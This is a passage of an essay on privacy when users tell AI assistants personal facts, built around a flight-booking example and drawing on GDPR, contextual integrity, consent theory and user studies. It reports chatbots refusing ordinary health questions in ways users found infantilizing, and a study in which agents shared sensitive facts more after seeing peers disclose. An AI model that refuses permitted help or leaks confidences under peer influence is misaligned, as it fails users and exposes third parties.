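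The best reply is that each task supplies its own purpose. The assistant as a whole may have no fixed purpose, but "book two flights" is specific enough to determine what data the agent needs. Article 25 supports this reading by referring to what is necessary for each specific purpose. The AEPD's advice allows an even finer test, based on what data each step of the booking requires.

| Item | Choosing flights | Completing the airline's form | Paying | Saving a note for later trips |
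|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport number | No | Yes | No | Only if she wants it saved |
| Her epilepsy | Perhaps, for the departure time | Only if she wants the airline to know | No | Only if she wants it saved |
| Her brother's medication | No | No | No | No |
| Bank password | No | No | No | No |

The test works well for the medication and the password, which no step requires. It also shows that the agent needs the passport number at only one step, so the agent should not include it in flight searches.

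Epilepsy is the difficult item because whether it is necessary depends on how narrowly the agent defines the task. On a strict reading, the agent would disregard it, since people with epilepsy can and do take overnight flights. But if the user wants a trip that suits her, the agent may need to consider her condition to find one. She presumably mentioned it for a reason, so it seems sensible for the agent to take it into account when choosing flights, though agents may not make such judgments reliably.

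The reply has a legal weakness because the GDPR expects the controller to specify its purposes, whereas here the user sets the task after the service is running. A provider could define its purpose as carrying out each user's request and let the request determine what data is necessary. Regulators might not accept this as specific enough, given the ICO's warning about broad purposes, but it would constrain the provider more than a purpose such as "personalizing our services".

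Memory is harder to justify this way because the later task does not exist yet. The agent cannot know in March what an October booking will require, and the ICO warns against saving a note about the user's epilepsy just in case it helps. A provider could ask her whether to save the note, or save it only if she requests it. Either option would give the note its own purpose. Saving everything by default and letting her delete it later would be hard to reconcile with Article 25.

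The reply also has little effect when a conversation has no outside task. If a user tells an assistant about her brother's illness because she is frightened for him, the assistant needs that information to respond sensibly. Minimization can still limit what the provider keeps afterwards and whom it shares that information with, but it cannot determine whether it was appropriate to tell an assistant something her brother told her in private.

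## When does telling an assistant something fit the norms of its setting?

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, evaluates a disclosure by the expectations of its social setting rather than the needs of a task. In the booking example, the theory gives the agent little reason to refuse most of what the user types, but good reasons to be careful about passing those facts on.

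### Flows and norms

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that public surveillance can violate privacy, even though cameras and shopper cards record what people do in plain view. A theory that protects only hidden facts gives weak grounds for objecting to such surveillance. Nissenbaum built instead on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society consists of distinct spheres, each with its own standards of justice. On her account, gathering information must suit the setting, and sharing it must follow the setting's norms of distribution.

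Helen Nissenbaum describes a setting, which she calls a "context", by its activities, roles, norms and purposes (the word doesn't refer here to the text a model reads). Her description appears in excerpts from her book *Privacy in Context* (2010) collected by Internet2, a technology consortium of American universities. Health care, for example, has doctors and patients, examinations and prescriptions, and the purpose of curing disease and relieving pain.

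An established norm is one that people in a setting already expect each other to follow, whether or not anyone has written it down. Friends don't repeat the details of each other's troubled marriages, while landlords may ask prospective tenants about their finances. To compare a new practice with such norms, Nissenbaum describes each movement of information, or "flow", by five parameters:

- **Subject:** the person the information is about.
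- **Sender:** whoever passes it on.
- **Recipient:** whoever gets it.
- **Information type:** for instance a diagnosis, a grade or a salary.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition on which it passes, such as in confidence, with consent, for payment or because the law compels it.

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity identifies people by their roles, so "a doctor" describes a recipient better than a name does. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) applies the theory to language models and notes that changing a single parameter can change what people expect. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) uses the example of a street camera. People on a street can usually see who is looking at them, and a camera removes that reciprocity, though its defenders say that any passer-by could see the same people.

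The book sets out a procedure of nine steps for judging a new practice, which reduce to five:

1. Describe the practice as flows, with the setting and all the parameters filled in.
2. Find the setting's established norms and note where the practice departs from them.
3. Treat any departure as a violation on its face, which a good enough justification can overcome.
4. Consider the harms and the effects on freedom, fairness and power.
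5. Ask whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting, and recommend for or against it.

For example, doctors depart from strict confidentiality when they report certain infectious diseases to health officials. Nissenbaum accepts the practice because it serves the purposes of health care. Passing diagnoses to employers would undermine those purposes, since patients who feared it might lie to their doctors or stay away.

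### Neither secrecy nor control

Some older theories equate privacy with keeping information from others. The legal scholar Ruth Gavison, quoted in Shmatikov's lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defined it as a limit on other people's access to a person. If privacy were secrecy, the user would lose some privacy with every fact she typed, and a careful agent would try to receive as little as possible.

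Nissenbaum sees no reason to presume against sharing. A client who asks about a lawyer's education doesn't violate the lawyer's privacy, because clients may expect to know. She also refuses to equate privacy with data minimization, and the two can give different answers. A customer can properly mention her epilepsy to a travel agent even though the ticket doesn't require it. But if she asked an AI agent to write to her brother's employer explaining his absences, the letter might require his diagnosis even though she has no right to share it.

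Alan Westin, an American legal scholar, gave the best-known account of privacy as control in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). He defined privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. On this view, a user's decision to mention her epilepsy largely settles whether sharing it is appropriate. Her decision is not enough to justify disclosing her brother's medication, because he has the same claim over facts about himself.

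Nissenbaum describes privacy as a right to live in a world where information mostly moves as people expect, and where those expectations support the purposes of social life. She denies that it is a right to control information. On her view, the user's wishes are relevant, but other people's expectations also matter.

### The booking as a set of flows

*IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) notes that data can be about more than one person. The same is true of a single message, so it helps to split the user's message into four flows.

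| Information type | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport number | The user | The user | The company running the booking agent | Given so that the agent can complete the airline's form |
| Epilepsy | The user | The user | The same company | Offered freely to help plan the trip |
| HIV medication | Her brother | The user | The same company | Passed on without his agreement, after he told her in confidence |
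| Bank password | The user | The user | The same company | Given to save time, against the bank's usual rules |

The closest familiar setting is a travel agency. Its customers hand over passport details and sometimes mention a health condition that affects how they travel, so both disclosures fit its norms. A travel clerk's job doesn't require the name of a relative's HIV medication. The brother presumably told his sister about it as family, though we can't tell from the message alone whether he treats it as a secret. Sharing the password breaks the banking norm that customers keep their passwords to themselves, regardless of what a travel agency would accept.

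These are only the flows into the agent. Information about the user's epilepsy can go further, and each onward flow needs its own assessment. In the next table, the subject is always the user and the information type is always a health condition.

| Sender | Recipient | Transmission principle | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The company running the agent | Offered to help plan this trip | Yes |
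| The agent, acting for her | The airline | Sent without her asking | No |
| The agent, acting for her | The airline | Sent because she wants help on board | Yes |
| The agent | The company's memory system | Kept for any later conversation | Doubtful |
| The company | An advertiser | Shared for marketing | No |

The two airline rows differ only in the transmission principle. A travel clerk who mentioned a customer's epilepsy to an airline unprompted would be overstepping, and the airline might then ask the customer for a doctor's letter before letting her board. If the customer has asked for help on the flight, telling the airline is part of the clerk's job.

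Memory is hard to fit into the theory because the same company holds the fact before and after the agent saves it. The information has not clearly reached a new recipient, but the terms have changed, because a fact shared for help with one trip can now be used to help with anything. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, has urged her to add a parameter for use, and in 2019 she wrote that she was increasingly persuaded. Assistants strengthen his case because a note about the user's health, saved while planning a holiday, could resurface when she asks for help with an email to her manager, and a workplace has different norms about health information.

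The advertising row is plausible, although practice varies. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) report OpenAI's statement that advertisers in ChatGPT receive neither raw conversations nor memories. They also describe trackers inside conversational AI services that send prompts and automatically generated chat titles to companies with advertising businesses. A title such as "Daytime flights for a traveller with epilepsy" would reveal the condition even without the rest of the chat.

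### What consent can and cannot do

The user chose to type all four items, but Nissenbaum treats consent as only one of many transmission principles, along with confidentiality, need, legal compulsion and reciprocity. A norm may also require someone else's consent, such as a parent's or guardian's.

Consent is sometimes unnecessary, as when a doctor must report an infectious disease. It is also sometimes insufficient, because another parameter, such as the recipient, is wrong. When the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data about Facebook users, people objected to the missing consent, but Nissenbaum points out that they also objected to Cambridge Analytica as the recipient.

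People also agree to things they can't foresee. Nissenbaum's *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) criticizes notice-and-consent, in which a website publishes its terms and treats the user's agreement as permission. She argues that clearer privacy policies would not fix this system, because it assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. She would instead set substantive norms for each setting, covering what data a website may collect, whom it may share the data with, and on what conditions.

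Agents make her objection stronger. In a travel-booking example from Kochar and colleagues, the user's main agent delegates the trip to a travel agent's software, which passes the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent and uses a separate booking system. The user typically knows only the agent they spoke to, so they can hardly have made an informed choice about the other recipients.

Consent still matters a lot in some settings. Nissenbaum allows that the designer of an app for friends might reasonably make the subject's consent the only condition for sharing. In the booking, the user's request for help on board is enough to make it appropriate to tell the airline. Her consent does much less to justify sharing the password, because the bank's rule also protects the bank and its other customers from fraud. For her brother's medication, the relevant consent would be his, as it is under the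 GDPR.

### Who is the recipient?

Both tables list a company as the recipient of what the user types, but she may think she is talking to the model. Her words may also reach staff and contractors who review chats, and services connected to the assistant. These recipients have different roles, so a disclosure that suits one may not suit another.

A user who treats the assistant as a private notebook may believe that nobody receives what they write. The theory concerns information that passes between parties, so it would not apply to writing in a notebook. It is unclear whether the model counts as a party, since it answers like a person but has no established social role with duties. The company that runs the assistant clearly is a party, because it holds the chat and decides who can see it.

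Telling an AI assistant something can start several flows of information, and each should be judged separately. Keeping a mention of the user's epilepsy in a chat so that the agent can plan the trip is one flow. Showing that chat to a contractor who rates replies is another, with a new recipient and a new purpose. Google warns users about human reviewers, which makes the second flow less surprising. But on Nissenbaum's account, notice alone doesn't make a flow appropriate; otherwise, companies could create any norm they liked by announcing it.

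Of all these flows, the agent controls only the searches, forms and notes that it writes, so its judgment about recipients matters most there.

### One assistant, many settings

A travel agency is a good comparison for a booking agent, but people also use the same assistant for other things. They describe symptoms to it as if to a doctor, give it forms to complete as if to a clerk, and confide in it as if to a friend. These roles have different norms. A friend who forgot the user's epilepsy would seem careless, whereas a ticket clerk who mentioned it a year later would seem intrusive. Whether the assistant should remember the epilepsy depends partly on which of these roles it resembles.

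In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to general-purpose models. Developers of earlier systems usually designed for one application and could choose privacy safeguards to suit it. Now one system handles both grammar corrections and medical questions, which encourages a single safeguard for everything. Ganesh and colleagues examined 31 papers on protecting the privacy of prompts and found that over three-quarters proposed methods meant for all uses. All 11 publicly available tools they found were also for general chatbot use.

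They recommend separate deployments where possible, such as ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare. A product that handles only health questions can have norms closer to a clinic's, and its provider can manage the data separately. This would help a user who knows in advance that she wants to discuss her health, but it would do less for the booking message, which combines travel, health, banking and family in a few lines.

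Alexandra Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, challenges how Nissenbaum judged companies that log people's web searches in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (2025). Nissenbaum compared the web with a library, where librarians keep borrowing records confidential, and concluded that search companies should keep search records confidential too. Prégent replies that newspapers and broadcasters are also public sources of information, and that comparing the web with them would have led to a more lenient verdict. Even in libraries the norm was open to dispute, because the USA Patriot Act gave the American government access to readers' records after the September 11 attacks.

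Prégent argues from Nissenbaum's own premises. If norms have authority because they developed within a particular setting to serve its purposes, an evaluator can't simply apply them to another. An evaluator who picks a convenient comparison may also never notice a departure from the norms, and so never begin the closer moral assessment. Prégent concludes that evaluators can use the theory to judge technologies that upset existing norms only after new norms have settled.

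Lawyers could exploit this looseness. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis predicts that if courts adopted the theory, companies would usually beat individuals because they can afford to argue at length for the comparison that suits them. An assistant's provider might compare its product to a personal secretary when defending its memory feature, and to a shop when defending advertising. Diamantis doesn't claim that any other theory would do better.

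Nissenbaum conceded part of the criticism in 2019, when she wrote that it may be impossible to find established norms to compare a new practice with, though she thought this left her theory no worse off than other accounts that rely on social norms. In that case, an evaluator can skip the comparison, map the flows of information, and directly weigh people's interests, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Prégent doubts that this works for disruptive technologies, because they unsettle the values as well as the norms. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, Van de Poel (2022) similarly worries that the theory's preference for existing norms is a poor guide when technology raises new kinds of moral problem.

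These objections are weaker against the booking example than against assistants in general. Prégent herself sees no problem in applying existing health care norms to virtual assistants that help doctors. A booking agent likewise takes over a familiar job in a familiar setting, so travel agency norms are a reasonable guide.

The frightened user who tells an assistant about her brother's illness is a harder case. The assistant is not her friend or his doctor, and people have had little time to agree on what it may do with information shared in confidence. Weighing the likely benefits and harms still gives a partial answer. Talking may help her, and it probably does her brother little harm if the information goes no further, but he could suffer badly if it reached his employer or an insurer. Listening is therefore easier to justify than saving or sharing what she says.

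### How researchers have used the theory

Many researchers who test language models on privacy cite contextual integrity. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) examined nine works that do so and concluded that none applied the theory fully. They checked each work against four of the theory's principles: that privacy means appropriate flow of information, that norms determine what is appropriate, that a flow needs all five parameters, and that the norms themselves need ethical scrutiny.

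Eight of the nine replaced appropriate flow with goals such as data minimization, legal compliance or preventing leaks of sensitive facts. One system, for instance, treated anything irrelevant to a task as private. Seven specified all five parameters, so the researchers had mostly adopted the theory's vocabulary. But all nine used stand-ins for norms, such as statutes, surveys or simple rules to share as little as possible, and none examined whether the norms were legitimate.

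Laws are an imperfect stand-in for a setting's norms because lawful conduct, such as photographing a stranger on a train, can still violate privacy. Surveys are imperfect too, because they record individual preferences, and a norm may serve a common good that some individuals dislike. In the booking example, a test that equated privacy with data minimization might penalize an agent for using information about epilepsy to choose a daytime flight, even though the user shared it for that purpose.

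The criticism also has limits. Three of the nine works deliberately left the legitimacy of norms out of their scope. Nissenbaum has written that people may accept the idea of appropriate flow without adopting the rest of the theory, which gives researchers some room to borrow from it. A model also has to act on some evidence of what people expect, and laws and surveys are obvious sources. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys as a starting point and say that the existing work is not obsolete, but they want researchers who only borrow from the theory to say so.

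Ganesh and colleagues agree with the critics that engineers cannot solve the problem with algorithms alone, because deciding what is appropriate also takes institutions and public debate. *Got a Secret?* (2026), a study of agents that interact with one another, adds that existing tests define a setting too narrowly, usually as a task such as emailing a boss. In its experiments, agents became more likely to treat sensitive facts as shareable after seeing their peers disclose information. An agent that keeps a secret when tested alone may therefore share it in a group.

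*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* argues that people judge what is appropriate using knowledge that the text of a conversation doesn't contain. If a woman tells an agent "my brother takes this medicine," her words don't reveal whether he told only her or speaks about it publicly. An agent that cannot tell should probably ask her before passing the fact on.

### Receiving and passing on

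The theory gives no general reason for an agent to refuse what a user offers. Sharing the passport number and mentioning the epilepsy both fit the norms of booking travel, so an agent that refused this information would not protect anyone's privacy. The password most warrants a warning, because handing it over does break a norm.

When the user types in the brother's medication, any breach of confidence happens then, before the agent can act. The agent could still ignore the fact, leave it out of memory and keep it off the airline's form. Each step would prevent a further flow of the information that the brother has no reason to expect.

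In her book, Nissenbaum rejects the idea that information shared with one party is then "up for grabs" for everyone else. An agent that receives a fact for one purpose therefore needs a separate justification for sending it elsewhere, even if the user disclosed it willingly.

Of the five ways to decline, the theory gives the strongest support to "not passing it on". It supports "not storing it" when the agent would keep a fact on broader terms than the user had in mind. The case for "not using it" is weaker, at least until the theory has a settled account of use. A blanket rule against use would be a mistake. The user with epilepsy, for example, mentioned her condition so that the agent would take it into account.

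## Is it not the user's own choice?

Under contextual integrity, a user's consent is one consideration among several. Many users would object that their consent should settle the matter. The woman booking the flights decided to mention her epilepsy, and she might resent an agent that second-guessed her.

Her argument has four premises:

- **Competence:** she is an adult who can run her own affairs.
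- **Ownership:** the data is hers to share.
- **Understanding:** she knows what she is doing when she types it.
- **Harm:** if something goes wrong, she bears most of the cost.

If all four hold, the agent should respect her choice by accepting what she offers and using her condition to choose flights. She expressed no wish about whether the agent should keep a note of it until October, so keeping no note does not override any decision she made. Refusing the booking or ignoring a fact she wanted the agent to use would interfere with her choice much more.

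### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two forms of it in *Harm to Self* (1986). Hard paternalism permits interference even with a competent adult's fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Ignorance, pressure, immaturity and a disturbed state of mind can make a choice less voluntary.

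Feinberg discussed John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander may stop him to warn him, since he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If he already knows the bridge is unsafe and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism, which could justify stopping the man even then. On his view, an agent may warn the user about sharing her bank password, but it may not keep obstructing her once she has understood the warning.

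Feinberg also thought that a choice must be more clearly voluntary when the possible harm is graver or harder to reverse. A leaked diagnosis is harder to undo than a leaked password, so an agent has good reason to check with the user before sending her diagnosis to an outsider, even though pasting in a password looks more reckless.

He was writing about criminal law, whereas an agent that declines data doesn't threaten the user with punishment, and the user can go elsewhere. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused to discuss a subject. Being able to switch makes a refusal less coercive than a law, but also less protective, because a user who repeats her story to a second assistant has told two companies.

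### Children and people in crisis

Adults, unlike children, are normally presumed competent to decide for themselves. Where an online service relies on consent to process personal data, the GDPR lets children give that consent themselves only from the age of 16, which member states may lower to 13. A 14-year-old who adds her school and home address to a homework question may have little idea who could misuse them.

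An agent usually doesn't know a user's age, and checking it would mean collecting more personal data. If there are obvious signs that the user is a child, such as a mention of her school year, the agent can store nothing and explain in simple words what to leave out. Her age does not justify turning her away. If she is describing abuse at home, refusing to listen because the details are private could do her serious harm.

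Young adults are a less obvious case. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026) point out that developers aim their safeguards for young people at minors, so an 18-year-old gets the adult product while still maturing. They held a two-day workshop with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino participants aged 18 to 24, who complained that chatbots gave generic advice about problems such as parental pressure. The participants wanted a chatbot to begin by asking about details such as ethnicity and household, and they rarely brought up privacy.

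That doesn't make them incompetent. They had a sensible reason to disclose more, and an agent that declined the information would give them the same generic advice they disliked. They seemed to overlook the risks, which an agent can point out to them as easily as to a 50-year-old.

Someone with a psychiatric diagnosis may still be able to make this choice. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United Kingdom who had conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder and used chatbots for support. Nine said they would want a human instead for crises or severe trauma. The researchers excluded people with conditions such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, so the interviews provide little evidence about users who are losing touch with reality.

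People in an acute crisis may well be unable to weigh a privacy risk, but privacy is then rarely the most urgent risk. If someone writes that she is about to harm herself and gives her address, the agent should respond to the danger first. The address could help someone reach her, and a warning about oversharing would waste time. Protection for her data has to come from measures that require nothing of her at that moment, such as not saving crisis conversations to memory.

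### Whose data is it?

The user's epilepsy and passport number are her own information to share, but her brother's medication is not. Her password is only partly hers to share, because the bank's rules also apply to it.

Users often share other people's data along with their own. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang et al., 2023), a study of chats that ChatGPT users had shared through a browser extension, describes a user who asked for advice about poor living conditions. The user pasted in an email exchange containing the name, email address and phone number of the staff member handling the complaint. The autonomy argument covers the user's own details but not the staff member's.

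### What people disclose

Whether users understand what they are doing is partly a factual question, and researchers have studied it since the early days of ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues coded 200 conversations, many chosen because an automated detector had flagged them, and confirmed personal data in 106. Some of it served no purpose, such as two phone numbers left in faulty code that users wanted help with. In another chat, a user had ChatGPT play a therapist and revealed more with each piece of advice it gave, so the user never made a single decision to disclose everything.

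A larger early study, *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), drew on a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose users had received free access in return for sharing their chats. A detector found some personal data in over 70% of the sampled queries, and in about half of the translation requests. Almost 15% touched on sensitive topics that such detectors are not built to catch, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

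The 70% figure overstates the problem, because most of the detected items were names of people and organizations, and some of the people were fictional. Free access may also have attracted people with unusual requests. Still, these users had agreed to share their chats, and some typed in real secrets. The chats don't show whether they had forgotten the agreement or didn't mind.

Surveys suggest people guard some kinds of data closely. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. Among those who used them at work, more than nine in ten said they had never shared a password, bank account or passport number while doing so. Among those who used them in their free time, 37% said they entered nothing sensitive, while 26% said they never edited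 sensitive details out. The true figures for sharing may be higher because, as Grosse and Ebert note, someone who asks what to do about their depression may not realize they have disclosed anything.

*From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) found a similar pattern among 267 American users, recruited largely through social media and acquaintances. They were most cautious about card numbers, social security numbers and phone numbers, and more willing to share preferences and facts about their relationships. Some of this caution may be misplaced, since a bank will replace an exposed card number within days, whereas details about a marriage can't be replaced.

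### What they think happens next

Users tend to know little about what companies do with their words. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 54% did not know that a provider could use their chats to improve its models, and 77% were unsure whether they could opt out.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their data, and 13 had never read a privacy policy. Seven believed that laws such as HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, protected their chats. HIPAA doesn't apply to most chatbot companies, because it covers only health care providers and certain related businesses.

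Some users err toward distrust and expect worse than the companies promise. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) studied women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Most of them, 15 participants, thought a company would probably keep copies of chats they had deleted. OpenAI says it normally deletes them within 30 days, with exceptions. *Beyond PII* (2025) sums up earlier research as finding that users make little use of privacy controls and often misjudge what opting out of training or deleting data does.

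People can also reveal things they never state. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*. They took 240 profiles from an American health survey and had one model play each person in a chat with another model acting as a supportive chatbot. They told the first model to treat personal facts as private and to stay vague about sensitive ones. A model then tried to infer 21 facts about the person, such as age, occupation and history of counselling, from the conversation alone.

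It recovered 33% of the average profile when only its first guess for each fact counted, and 41% when up to three guesses counted, though three guesses will always include the right answer on a three-level scale. In 239 of the 240 conversations, it correctly inferred at least one sensitive fact about the person's mental health. People in greater distress were no more exposed than others.

The experiment used simulated conversations instead of real users, so it shows what a model can infer but not what people expect it to infer. The simulated conversations revealed about as many facts as real counselling transcripts, roughly nine each. But they revealed the severity of depression about three times as often, so the results for mental health are probably too high. They revealed age and sex less often. Even allowing for these differences, a user who describes a bad week at work can hardly list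 in advance everything the description reveals.

### How much must she understand?

The legal scholar Daniel Solove doubts that better information would solve this. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argued that people deal with too many organizations to manage their privacy with each, and that much of the harm comes from combining facts that seemed harmless separately. Even a well-informed, rational person cannot estimate the harm from disclosing a fact when that harm depends on what others later combine it with. In the simulated mental health chats, the same difficulty arises within a single conversation.

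Solove called the conflict a dilemma, because letting someone else decide for the user would deny her the freedom that consent is supposed to protect. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he proposed that the law treat most consent to data use as partial. A company could act on that consent but would owe duties in return, including duties not to thwart people's reasonable expectations or expose them to unreasonable risk.

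A user who asks an agent to book flights with her epilepsy in mind understands enough to make that choice, but not enough for it to authorize everything a company might later do with the information. If consent required understanding all the consequences, few patients could consent to see a doctor, since most don't know who can open their records.

Some users also understand the risk and accept it. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Of these, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that the conversations would stay private. Yet 47% discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% discussed their finances. Tran and colleagues see a disconnect between concern and behaviour, but a person can regard a subject as sensitive and still decide that help with it is worth the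 risk, as people do when they consult a lawyer. The survey cannot distinguish users who made that decision from users who were careless.

On average, the same users rejected giving ChatGPT access to their emails, search history or devices, even for a subscription worth $200. In hypothetical cases where ChatGPT conversations went to an outside organization, they found the sharing more appropriate if someone had asked for their consent or removed identifying details. People who tell a chatbot a great deal may therefore still object strongly when an agent looks for more on its own or sends what they said elsewhere.

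### Who bears the harm?

If a user's diagnosis leaks, she is the one who may lose a job or pay more for insurance. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people, 13 of whom worried that their chats might reach employers, insurers or other outsiders. Seven who took no precautions recognized that they might be harmed but cared more about immediate relief. Five shared freely partly because they hoped their data might improve the technology for others, a generous reason that they are entitled to act on.

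But the harm can come years after the benefit. A 20-year-old who feels better after a long conversation tonight may be 30 when an employer reads it. In *An Ethical Duty to Protect One's Own Information Privacy?* (2013), the philosopher and legal scholar Anita Allen argued that people have an ethical duty to take some care of their own privacy, partly out of respect for themselves and their future interests. In *Unpopular Privacy* (2011), she had gone further and defended some laws that protect people's privacy whether or not they want it.

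A duty to oneself would make careless disclosure a fault as well as a risk, but it doesn't follow that an agent should enforce the duty. The user also owes herself treatment when she is ill and some company when she is lonely, and sharing personal details with an assistant may help with both. Allen's argument gives an agent a reason to make careful disclosure easy. It supports refusing the data much less, since an agent rarely knows enough about a user's life to judge that she has neglected herself.

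The premise about harm also breaks down wherever a disclosure exposes relatives or colleagues.

### Telling only a machine

An agent that declined personal details would also do harm, especially to people with few others to talk to. One man told Purohit and Heuer that he had given ChatGPT information he had held back from his therapist, because it would not judge him. He also talked to it about his father's cancer to avoid burdening his father. Another participant found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with Microsoft's Copilot than with a doctor. A woman facing a family conflict had been told she would wait at least four months for professional help.

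About half of the Americans Kwesi and colleagues interviewed said professional care was too expensive or otherwise inaccessible. One, a transgender woman in a rural area, had no friends at the time and felt her family did not understand her problems. Advice to tell a person instead may be useless to someone in her position.

These accounts come from people who chose to use chatbots and kept using them, so they probably lean towards good experiences, and they don't establish that talking to a machine improved anyone's health. But they show that the details a cautious agent might call unnecessary can be the whole reason for the conversation.

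### How a refusal feels

Tang and colleagues studied refusals by surveying 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewing six of the users and ten of the professionals. The refusals concerned subjects that a model treated as unsafe. None was a refusal to receive personal data, but several came after a user disclosed something personal.

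One user told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though it hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He called such advice "infantilizing" because he obviously knew that doctors existed. Though meant to protect him, the refusal also made him feel watched, and he began to wonder what the company would do with his information now that the chatbot no longer seemed to be on his side.

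Others spoke of shame and betrayal. A professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI did not want to help. A user who has just confided a diagnosis could easily take "please don't share health information" as disgust at the diagnosis.

The survey results were milder than the interview results. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users gave example refusals an average of 3.64 and professionals gave them 4.07, both close to the middle. Participants expected the refusals' long-term effects to be better than their short-term ones, and one user later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him to get help. The examples came mainly from online complaints, which probably made refusals look worse than they usually are.

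The wording of a refusal made some difference. Users preferred a chatbot that asked what they meant before refusing, and one that attributed the refusal to its own limits instead of their behaviour. But one experienced user preferred a plain refusal to a soft evasion because she could at least tell what had happened.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors let clients speak freely, and the law restricts what they may do with what they hear. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), argued that some online companies should also be treated as fiduciaries, meaning that they must act in the interests of people who depend on them. Users depend on these companies, cannot see what they do with data and have little choice but to trust them. Balkin expected the companies' duties to be narrower than those of doctors.

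Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog make a related proposal in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. A company that designed its agent to ask one intimate question after another, because long chats keep customers paying, would break this duty even if users answered every question willingly.

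A duty of loyalty on the company largely removes the need to choose between overriding the user's decision and leaving her unprotected. She can tell the agent about her epilepsy, and the company is forbidden to use that information against her. The duty also protects people who don't understand how their data is handled better than consent does, just as a patient benefits from her doctor's duty without knowing how the clinic stores its files.

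Lina Khan and David Pozen argued against Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They said that directors of American companies already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business that earns its money by exploiting users' data cannot also be loyal to those users. Doctors, by contrast, do not normally make their living by selling advertisements matched to their patients' symptoms. Khan and Pozen also feared that the reassuring label "fiduciary" would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant firms or restricting their business models. Balkin has replied that directors must obey the law, so a statute could put duties to users first.

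The criticism is strongest against an assistant that depends on advertising. It is weaker against one that users pay for, though a company that sells subscriptions may still be tempted to prolong chats or train on them. Training an agent to be discreet does not make the company behind it loyal, but a warm, trustworthy manner may lead users to assume that the company is loyal too. Kwesi and colleagues found a similar mistake among their participants, who took a chatbot's apparent empathy as a sign of human-like accountability.

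### Explaining, generalizing and warning

Between silent acceptance and refusal, an agent has several milder options.

| Option | What the agent might tell the user | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what the task needs | The airline needs her passport number but not her brother's medication | Details she thought were required | Often comes after she has sent them |
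| Suggest a less specific version | Next time, she can simply ask for daytime flights | Health and family matters | Some tasks need the exact fact |
| Warn once, then carry on | She should change her password and use the secure sign-in form | Secrets that give access to money | She may ignore it |

Explanations suit soft paternalism because they correct the user's misunderstanding and leave the decision with her. They work best on a specific mistake, such as a user's claim that HIPAA protects the conversation, which the agent can correct in one sentence. The explanation has to be true, so an agent that doesn't know how long its provider keeps chats should say so and point to the provider's policy.

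Some users already make their details less specific. One woman interviewed by Kwesi and colleagues asked her chatbot to discuss her troubles as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. A user in the study by Zhang and colleagues replaced patients' names with a placeholder before asking for an analysis of their messages. An agent can also do this when it writes to outsiders, by searching for "daytime flights" without giving the reason. These methods hide a user's name better than the details of their life, since Wang and colleagues' model drew its inferences from ordinary conversation without needing a name.

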